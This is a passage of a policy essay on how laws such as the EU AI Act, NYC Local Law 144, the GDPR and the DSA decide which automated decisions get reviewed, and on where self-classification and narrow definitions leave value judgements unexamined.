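Checking every product first would also take a lot of officials. If a country had 20,000 AI products that might fall under the AI Act's list, and each took an official two days to check, the work would take 40,000 working days, or about 180 people working for a year. They would spend much of that time on products whose status nobody doubts. Companies would have to wait for an answer, even if their software turned out to be harmless.

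A company that judges whether its own system is covered has a conflict of interest, because it saves money by deciding the system isn't. A wrong decision is also hard to discover, because the people it affects never receive the notice that would have told them about the software. A rejected applicant, for example, is unlikely to complain about a ranking she doesn't know exists.

Income tax has the same problem, and many countries still let people assess themselves. This works tolerably well because people may have to file a return even if they owe nothing, and because employers and banks report much of the same income separately. Laws on automated decisions also rely on self-assessment, but with few similar safeguards.

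### Claiming the exemption under the AI Act

According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a provider that relies on the AI Act's Article 6(3) exemption for minor tasks must document its assessment that the exemption applies before it puts the system on the market. It must give this document to national authorities if they ask for it, and must register itself and the system in an EU database.

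In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to drop the registration requirement for exempted systems, calling it a disproportionate burden because such systems pose no significant risk (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025). But that is true only if providers have classified their systems correctly, and the register exists partly so that others can check. The EDPB and EDPS (2026), which speak for the EU's data protection authorities, warned that without registration, providers would have an incentive to wrongly claim the exemption and avoid public scrutiny.

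A better argument for the Commission would have been that a database full of scheduling tools and document converters could make the few doubtful products harder to find, and that authorities could still demand any provider's written assessment. But authorities would first have to know that the product existed.

The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union both restored the duty to register in their negotiating positions, and the final text of July 2026 includes it. In its recitals, the European Union calls registration of these systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". However, the legislators shortened the entry. According to the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, the provider still has to give its name and contact details, the product's name, its intended purpose, its status on the market and the exemption condition the provider relies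 on. The earlier wording, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex II*, also required a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and a list of the member states where the system was available.

Losing the summary matters more than losing the list of countries. Suppose a provider registers a program that "organises applications" and cites the condition for preparatory tasks. A reader could once have expected a sentence or two on why organising did not amount to ranking, but will now see which condition the provider chose without its reasoning. The change saves the provider little work, because it still has to write the full assessment. Without the list of countries, an official in Lisbon cannot tell from the entry whether the program is on sale in Portugal.

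Some entries will not be public at all. Under the European Commission's *Article 49*, systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. For an exempted system, the restricted entry does not even include the condition the provider relied on. (It is still supposed to include the list of member states, which the omnibus deleted from the annex without correcting the reference.)

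The larger gap concerns providers that never claim the exemption. A provider must document and register a system that has a listed use but that it considers harmless. If it concludes instead that the system has no listed use, these articles don't require it to record or register that conclusion. The table shows what records three providers of similar hiring software would leave.

| The provider's conclusion | Written record | Entry in the EU database |
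|---|---|---|
| The system is high-risk | Full technical documentation | Detailed, including how the system works and its instructions |
| It has a listed use but is exempt | An assessment, available to authorities | Short, with the purpose and the condition relied on |
| It has no listed use | None required by these rules | None |

A provider can best avoid attention by describing its product as a general office tool. Its sales materials might reveal what the product is really for, but someone would first have to be suspicious enough to read them.

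### What happens if the provider is wrong

An authority that has "sufficient reason" to doubt an exemption must evaluate the system. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply with the rules within a set period, as the European Commission's *Article 80* explains. The provider faces a fine if it misses that deadline, or if the authority establishes that the provider misclassified the system to get around the rules.

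Article 80 prescribes no fine for an honest mistake that the provider corrects in time. This is reasonable, because a small company that feared a fine for every error might treat a spell-checker as high-risk. But a provider that expects its claim to be wrong can also call it an honest mistake, and motives are hard to prove. If authorities checked a random 5% of exempted systems each year, a wrong claim would last 20 years on average, longer than most software stays on sale. A provider that was caught would then only have to do what it should have done at the start. Random checks would therefore deter few providers, and enforcement depends largely on whether officials, competitors and journalists can identify the doubtful entries.

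Rejected applicants will get less help from the database. Public bodies must register their use of high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure, but private employers do not have to. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, on a trial site for the database, confirm these rules and the duty to register exempted systems. An applicant could look up a ranking tool if she knew its name, but she could not find out whether the supermarket that rejected her had used it.

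There are no figures yet on how many providers will claim the exemption. The omnibus did not postpone the article on registration, but that article will have little effect until the classification rules for listed uses apply in December 2027.

### New York City's missing notices

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish a bias audit and notify applicants if their hiring software meets the city's test for coverage. An employer that decides its software isn't covered doesn't have to explain that decision to anyone, and the city keeps no central collection of audits.

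For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked for audits and notices as if they were applying for jobs. In October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, they searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and gave employers a chance to correct them.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
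|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both. These figures do not show that about 95% of employers broke the law. An employer without an audit might not use such software, or might use it in a way that the city's test excludes. It might also be covered but be ignoring the law, unaware of it, or still looking for an auditor. Employers can send notices to applicants by post or email, which the students could not see because they did not apply. Some documents were also hard to find.

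The researchers use "null compliance" for cases where outsiders cannot tell whether a missing document is a breach, because they do not know whether the employer had to publish one. Of the employers that advertised jobs in the city, 253 had no visible audit. If none of them used covered software, every covered employer complied. If a tenth did, 14 of about 39 covered employers complied, or 36%. If half did, the rate was about 10%. Searching more websites would not narrow this range, because it would not show what each employer does internally.

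Only 26 employers replied, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them. One employer used such software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in New York City to comply with the law. Another had published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. It may have published the audit as a precaution, so even a published audit does not prove that the law applied to the employer.

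Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results, because an impact ratio below 0.8 for women or an ethnic group can lead to a discrimination claim under other laws. Of the 386 ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fell below that level, and several of them had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then decided not to publish it. The low count may therefore reflect unpublished audits as well as fair software. Although the city's fines could in theory reach $547,500 a year, a lawyer might reasonably consider a discrimination case the greater risk.

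The sample came mostly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about restaurants or warehouses. It also dates from the law's first months, when some employers may still have been preparing.

### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the law's enforcement. It covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*.

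The breaches were only "potential" ones because the state auditors faced the same uncertainty as the students. Still, both teams applied the same law to the same companies, so the law's wording alone cannot explain the difference between one and 17. The Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department had particular trouble identifying breaches when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. The Comptroller also criticises the department's handling of complaints.

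Relying on complaints is a poor way to enforce a law that employers break by not telling people something. The department has promised more active enforcement, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) treats the audit as a warning to companies. More inspections would help, but a small change to the law might help more. If the law had required every employer using ranking software to publish one sentence saying whether it considered the software covered, and why, the 23 employers that thought themselves exempt would have had to say so publicly. Under such a rule, an employer known to use ranking software would break the law by publishing nothing.

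### How often the answer is unclear

A vague test lets even an honest company choose the classification it prefers. In 2023 appliedAI, a Munich initiative that helps companies adopt AI, used draft versions of the AI Act to classify 106 AI systems from business areas such as personnel, marketing and production. It considered 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not decide about the other 40%.

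Of these 106 systems, 18% would be high-risk if providers resolved every unclear case in their own favour, and 58% if they treated every unclear case as high-risk. The Commission had expected between 5% and 15% when it proposed the Act, although the 106 systems were not a random sample of the market. The initiative also works with companies that would have to comply and so had an interest in showing that the draft was unclear.

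Marc Hauer and colleagues (2023) came to a similar view about the wording after working with experts in computer science and law to classify AI projects from a German national database. They found that the Act would regulate about 30% of the projects and that it was often unclear whether particular provisions applied.

Both studies are out of date because they predate the final version of the exemption and its rule on profiling, as well as the Commission's draft guidelines, which add many worked examples. The share of unclear cases has probably fallen since then, but nobody knows by how much. The appliedAI study also did not test how often companies get the answer wrong. Researchers could measure this by giving the same 50 product descriptions to several providers and an authority, then comparing their answers. Ideally, some of the providers would believe that classifying a product as covered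 would cost them money.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada leaves federal agencies less room for an overall judgement. An agency must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it uses an automated system to make or support administrative decisions about people. Officials answer roughly 100 questions, such as how long a decision's effects last and whether they can be reversed. The answers produce a score, which places the system at one of four impact levels.

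The level determines the agency's duties. At levels I and II the software may decide alone, while at levels III and IV a human must make the final decision. Canada first assesses how serious the effects are and then decides whether a human must take part, whereas Article 22 applies depending on whether a human takes part.

Agencies have less room to interpret a fixed score in their own favour than a phrase like "significant risk", but the score still contains value judgements. Some questions earn points for safeguards, such as consulting the people affected. An agency that earns at least 80% of those points gets a 15% deduction from its risk score. A system with 55% of the maximum risk score would normally be at level III, but the deduction would bring it below 50% and into level II. The agency would then no longer need a human to make the final decision. Whether good consultation should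 make up for not having a human decide is debatable. At least the government decided this once and in public, and every agency has to follow the same rule.

The officials who want the system still fill in the form. Having to answer specific questions and publish the results restrains them, because a critic can object that a refused visa is not "easily reversible". From level II upwards, an outside expert also has to review the system.

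Agencies also still decide whether they need to fill in the form. In 2024 Joanna Redden and colleagues at Western University in Ontario listed about 300 uses of AI and automation, nearly all by the federal government. Agencies had published fewer than 20 assessments at the time. Many of the listed tools do not help decide about individuals and so need no assessment, but the government had no public list of the tools it considered outside the rules, so it was hard to tell how many assessments were missing. The government published its first register of AI systems, with more than 400 entries, in November 2025.

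The Canadian method would be hard to extend to private companies. A government can order its own agencies to publish their answers, but a bank would object that the details of its scoring system were a trade secret. Colorado's presumption about rankings also gives less weight to an employer's own view, because the employer needs evidence to show that the act does not cover it.

### How complete are public registers?

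The Netherlands opened a public register of government algorithms in December 2022. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks how the government spends money and carries out policy, reported on a survey of 70 government organisations. They had 433 AI systems, only 5% of which were in the register. The law did not require registration, so the organisations were not breaking it by leaving out the other 95%.

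Compulsory registration does not guarantee much better results. The British government required its departments to use its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard from February 2024. According to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, it had published only 33 records by January 2025. Departments must publish a record if a tool significantly influences decisions that affect the public, or if it deals with the public directly. A department that considers a tool's influence insignificant publishes nothing, so a short register may mean that departments use few such tools, that they read the test narrowly or that they have not yet published the records they should.

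New York City publishes a yearly list of the algorithmic tools its agencies use, and it relies on the agencies to report them. A city spokesperson told City & State (2026) that the March 2026 list contained a record number of tools, but the increase may only show that agencies have become better at reporting.

The Dutch figure is more informative than any of these counts because the Court of Audit first asked organisations which systems they had and then looked for them in the register. Authorities could do the same with the EU database by asking large employers which hiring products they use. If a product was missing, its provider would have either failed to register it or concluded that it had no listed use, and the authority would have reason to ask which.

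## One outcome or the whole design: which value judgements no law examines

Once an authority knows that a law covers a ranking tool, it can investigate one applicant's rejection or the rule that ranked all 200 applicants. Lawyers disagree about which matters more. Some value judgements can't be detected from any single applicant's file, and others fall outside the law under either approach.

### The case for protecting the person

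If a lender wrongly refuses a woman a loan, it doesn't help her to hear that its model is fair on average. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban defend an individual right to challenge automated decisions. They start from due process, the principle in American law that nobody should lose something important without notice and a chance to respond.

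Such a right also doesn't depend on how many other people have the same problem. An authority with 20 inspectors may sensibly ignore one wrong refusal and look for a pattern, but the woman can pursue her own case even if the mistake in her file doesn't show up in any pattern.

### The case for examining the design

Some harms are too small for anyone to complain about. Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in the Council of Europe study that many small decisions can add up to a large effect, for example if automated pricing makes certain groups consistently pay more. If a shop's software charges one group 2% extra, a customer in that group who spends €5,000 a year there loses about €100. That isn't worth a lawsuit, but 200,000 such customers together lose about €20 million a year.

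Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar in Leuven, argued in *Beyond the Individual* (2021) that European rules on AI focus too much on harm to individuals and neglect harm to groups and society. She looked for remedies in environmental law, which lets authorities act against river pollution without a resident first proving that it made him ill.

Other harms are serious for the individual but visible only when many cases are compared. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of COMPAS, a program used in parts of the United States to predict whether defendants will commit another crime. In 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been labelled higher-risk. No defendant could have discovered this from their own score. The developer replied that a high score meant roughly the same chance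 of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

Both statements can be true, as these invented figures show.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled high-risk | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled high-risk and reoffend | 35 | 14 |
| Labelled high-risk and do not reoffend | 15 | 6 |

In both groups, the label is right for 70% of the people who receive it. But it wrongly marks 15 of the 50 people in group A who do not reoffend, or 30%, and only six of the 80 in group B, or 7.5%. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved that if two groups reoffend at different rates and the label is equally reliable for both, an imperfect score cannot also give them equal rates of both false positives and false negatives. Somebody has to choose which kind of equality to give up, and that choice has already been made by the time a judge reviews one defendant's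 score.

That is a strong reason to examine designs, but individual hearings are still needed. Even if a regulator accepted the score as the best available compromise, the 15 people in group A would still have a label they did not deserve. Kaminski argued in 2019 that the law needs both kinds of protection.

### Seven decisions and four tests

The next table applies the main scope tests to seven decisions. It assumes that software alone refuses the loan and calculates the benefit, that the recruiter reads only the top 20 of 200 applications, and that the Californian companies are large enough for the state's privacy rules to apply.

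| Decision | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act | California privacy rules | Vehicle rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score that settles a loan | Yes: significant effect, no human | Yes: listed use, if the software counts as AI | Yes, unless the data are exempt | Not a vehicle |
| Ranked list of job applicants | Probably, for the 180 people nobody reads about | Yes: listed use | Probably, for the same 180 | Not a vehicle |
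| Car's passing distance | No: no significant decision about a particular person | Mostly left to vehicle law | No: not a listed type of decision | Partly: overall safety and minimum gaps |
| Car's unavoidable collision | Doubtful: grave effect, but the car does not know who the pedestrian is | Mostly left to vehicle law | No: not a listed type of decision | Germany and EU: a specific rule; UK, UN and US: overall safety |
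| Fixed benefits formula | Yes: legal effect, no human | No: people wrote all the rules | No: a public agency is not a business | Not a vehicle |
| Social media feed | Usually not: one video rarely has a significant effect | Usually not: not a listed use | No: not a listed type of decision | Not a vehicle |
| Chatbot's advice on ending treatment | Probably not: the family and doctors decide | No, unless the provider offers it as a medical tool | No: the advice does not grant or deny care | Not a vehicle |

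The law covers decisions about loans and jobs best, because legislators had them in mind, but even there it has gaps. California's privacy act exempts personal data governed by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which covers much of the customer data banks hold. An ordinary bank loan may therefore fall outside the state's rules even when no human sees the application.

A decision can also meet a test without anyone examining the value judgement behind it. The credit score can meet three of the four tests, and the lender can still set the cut-off.

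### Software too simple to count as AI

The AI Act applies only to a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition into seven elements and treat inference as the indispensable one. A system does not have to keep learning after its release to qualify, but the definition excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people and software that makes very basic predictions, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

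A benefits formula is normally outside the Act, even if it determines how much a family has to live on. The distinction is a fine one, because the European Commission does count expert systems as AI. These programs, such as early software for medical diagnosis, reason from knowledge that specialists have written down. Whether rule-based software falls within the Act therefore depends on whether it draws conclusions from the rules or merely applies them, so a program using doctors' rules can be covered when one using benefits officials' rules is not.

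Credit scoring caused more trouble. Many lenders use logistic regression, a long-established statistical method that weights each fact about an applicant, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The Commission's departments disagreed over whether the Act covered it, which delayed the guidelines, according to *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU’s definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025). This mattered because much of the Act does not apply to tools that are not AI systems, as Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) pointed out.

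The published wording excludes systems used to improve mathematical optimisation, or to speed up or approximate traditional methods "such as linear or logistic regression". Lenders have an interest in reading this as an exemption for every regression. But the Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that regression is excluded only when it helps with optimisation, and that a regression that helps decide who gets a benefit is still AI.

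ICCL probably has the better argument. Legislators listed credit scoring as a high-risk use, and the listing would achieve little if the law did not cover one of the most common scoring methods. The group also objects to the Commission's suggestion that long use of a method may indicate that it is only basic data processing, since a method's age has no bearing on whom it harms. The general section of the Commission's 2026 draft on high-risk systems does not settle the matter and refers readers back to the 2025 guidelines.

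Even on ICCL's reading, the definition can treat two identical decisions differently. Suppose a credit manager relies on experience to give applicants 20 points for each year in their job and 100 for owning a home. At another bank, a regression on past loans produces the same points. Both banks refuse the same people, but the AI Act covers only the second. Article 22 of the GDPR covers both if no employee is meaningfully involved.

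Simple software can do serious damage. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated benefit debts by averaging people's annual income over the year. A student who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when she earned nothing. She then had to find old payslips to disprove the debt. In 2020 the government agreed to refund about 470,000 debts. The arithmetic was wrong, but officials had also decided that claimants rather than the state should bear the burden of missing records, and no definition of AI would have covered that decision.

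There are still sound reasons to keep such formulas out of the AI Act. Many of its duties, such as checking training data for bias, make no sense for a formula that has no training data, and a wider definition could cover many ordinary spreadsheets. Parliament may also have debated a benefits formula before officials programmed it, and a claimant who can read the rule can challenge it in court. The case for leaving a formula out is much weaker when an agency invents the formula itself and doesn't publish it.

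### Moral advice from a chatbot

A man is on a ventilator, and his doctors think he has a one-in-ten chance of going home. His daughter asks a general-purpose chatbot whether she should agree to stop treatment. Any answer that goes beyond medical facts involves weighing a small chance of more life against weeks of discomfort, and perhaps her exhaustion against what he would have wanted. If 100,000 families asked the same chatbot in a year and its usual leaning changed the decisions of 2% of them, the chatbot would affect 2,000 patients.

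Advice of this kind can influence people without their noticing. In 2023 Sebastian Krügel and colleagues showed 767 Americans advice written by ChatGPT, then asked them whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. The advice shifted their answers even when they knew it came from a chatbot, yet 80% said they would have judged the same way without it. The dilemma was artificial and the model is now old. The effect could also be smaller for a daughter at a hospital, because she has doctors to talk to.

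The AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include this advice, and the European Commission treats the list as exhaustive. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a chatbot is high-risk if it answers an official's legal questions about one person's application for care benefits, because the answers materially influence the official's decision. The daughter's decision could end her father's life, but the advice she receives is not covered because she is not an official deciding on a benefit.

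If a provider sold the chatbot for making treatment decisions, medical device law would apply and the chatbot would probably count as high-risk. A chatbot marketed for every purpose could also become high-risk because of a listed use such as hiring, but that might not help the daughter. When a system produces credit scores among other things, the European Commission would check compliance only for the high-risk purpose. If it treated chatbots the same way, their moral advice would go unexamined.

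The Act sets separate duties for providers of the general-purpose models behind such chatbots. They must document their models, inform companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

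Systemic risks can include foreseeable, large-scale harm to public health, fundamental rights or society, which seems broad enough to cover bad advice to thousands of families. But the official code of practice, which providers may follow to show compliance, concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and harmful manipulation. A chatbot that honestly but consistently favours continuing treatment fits none of these categories well. The company therefore has no clear duty to find out which option its model favours, let alone to justify it.

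The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, may come closer. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA. It was the first such designation for an AI chatbot, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). From January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce certain risks to society, including those to public health and mental well-being.

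It is unclear how much of ChatGPT this covers. The designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use its search function, but many conversations involve no search. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, the chat function might also count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If it doesn't, the law could cover the daughter's question only when ChatGPT looks up survival rates on the web, not when it answers from memory. Vermeulen and Lemoine also expect the designation to give outside researchers access to data, which may be the most practical way to detect a leaning that no individual user can see.

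### What a feed shows next

A feed makes thousands of decisions for each user, and hardly any would matter alone. One sad video does little harm to a lonely teenager, but 40 in a row might be harmful. A test of single decisions will nearly always miss this kind of harm, so the DSA covers the design of the whole system. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their systems create and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them.

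In November 2026, the European Commission applied these duties to the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommendations (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). The concern was the repetition of similar videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). The Commission provisionally found that TikTok had neither assessed this risk properly nor done enough to reduce it.

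The Commission had already objected to TikTok's infinite scroll in February. TikTok called those findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). It could face a fine of up to 6% of its parent company's worldwide turnover. In July the Commission made similar findings about autoplay and infinite scroll on Facebook and Instagram (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU*). None of these findings is final.

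The word "proportionate" makes the value judgement explicit. Suppose a platform with a million teenage users limits how many videos about sadness it shows in a row. The number who end up in a harmful sequence falls from 5,000 to 2,000, but 20,000 others lose videos that made them feel less alone. TikTok would decide on that trade-off first, and the Commission could then reject its decision. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act provides a comparable check on a lender's cut-off.

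Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, draws on research by Amnesty International and wants binding design rules rather than negotiated fixes. A ban on autoplay, for instance, would be easy to check, and the Commission would not have to argue at length with each platform. But it would impose the same rule on adults who like autoplay and teenagers who cannot sleep because of it.

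A platform with 40 million users in the EU must explain the main criteria behind its recommendations and protect minors, but it falls below the size threshold for the full assessment of systemic risks. The risk duties also don't give users a hearing about what their feeds showed them.

### Military and national security uses

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor operates them. But if the police also use an army's image-recognition software for ordinary investigations, the Act applies to that use. The GDPR also excludes national security, and California's privacy rules apply only to businesses.

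EU legislators gave two reasons for excluding military and national security uses from the AI Act. National security remains each member state's responsibility under the EU treaties, and the legislators considered international law the better framework for armed conflict. Under international law, a commander may not launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. This test is more openly moral than anything in the AI Act.

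It applies to each attack, though, while a judgement built into software can affect all of them. Suppose a system marks people as fighters when it estimates a probability of at least 80%. If its estimates are accurate, about 20 of every 100 people it marks at exactly that level are civilians. Raising the threshold to 95% would reduce that number to about five, but the system would miss more fighters, who might go on to kill others. Many states have a duty to review new weapons before using them, and a review could examine the threshold. But states conduct these reviews themselves and publish little about them.

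An enemy who knew the threshold could exploit it, and a regulator of hiring software would be a strange choice to judge it. These are reasons for a confidential review by people with the right expertise, rather than no review. Several countries already let independent commissioners with security clearance inspect their intelligence services.

### Outside one law or outside all of them

Most of the systems that one law in the table misses are covered by another. The benefits formula is outside the AI Act, but the GDPR applies and a court can review the agency's decision. The feed fails all four tests, but the DSA covers it if the platform is large enough. Military software remains subject to the law of war.

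The chatbot's advice comes closer to escaping the law entirely, but general law still applies in part. Under a directive that EU countries must apply to new products from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and its maker can be liable for death or injury caused by a defect. If the chatbot had falsely told the daughter that nobody survives her father's illness, a lawyer could argue that it was defective. If it had only made a value judgement, giving more weight to his comfort than to his small chance of recovery, the lawyer would struggle to identify a defect.

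A robotaxi company's choice of passing distance can escape legal scrutiny in the same way, since more than one distance may meet the safety standard. A small platform's feed may be another example if the company shows no illegal content and treats minors properly.

### The cost of examining everything

Not every value judgement a machine makes needs review. The European Commission expects the "vast majority" of AI systems to face no duties at all under the AI Act, and regards this as a strength. Most software does things like sorting photographs or correcting spelling, and if the law required a justification for every trade-off, the serious ones would be hard to find among the paperwork. Zuiderveen Borgesius also argues for rules for each sector rather than general rules for algorithmic decisions, because different values are at stake in insurance and in policing.

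Reviewing a chatbot's outcomes one at a time would be unworkable. At two minutes per conversation, a service with a billion conversations a day would need more than four million reviewers working eight-hour days. It would also be a serious invasion of privacy, because strangers would read what people write about personal matters, such as a dying parent.

These objections are much weaker against reviewing the design. An authority could put 500 invented questions about ending treatment to the model and spend six minutes on each answer, which would take 50 hours and expose nobody's conversations. It would be harder to decide what to do with the results. Religious and secular families disagree about when to stop treatment, and a government that approved only one kind of advice would be taking sides on a question that many people think it should stay out of. The authority could instead require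 the company to publish the answers and let the public judge them, but the company might then train its model to sound balanced on those 500 questions without changing its other advice.
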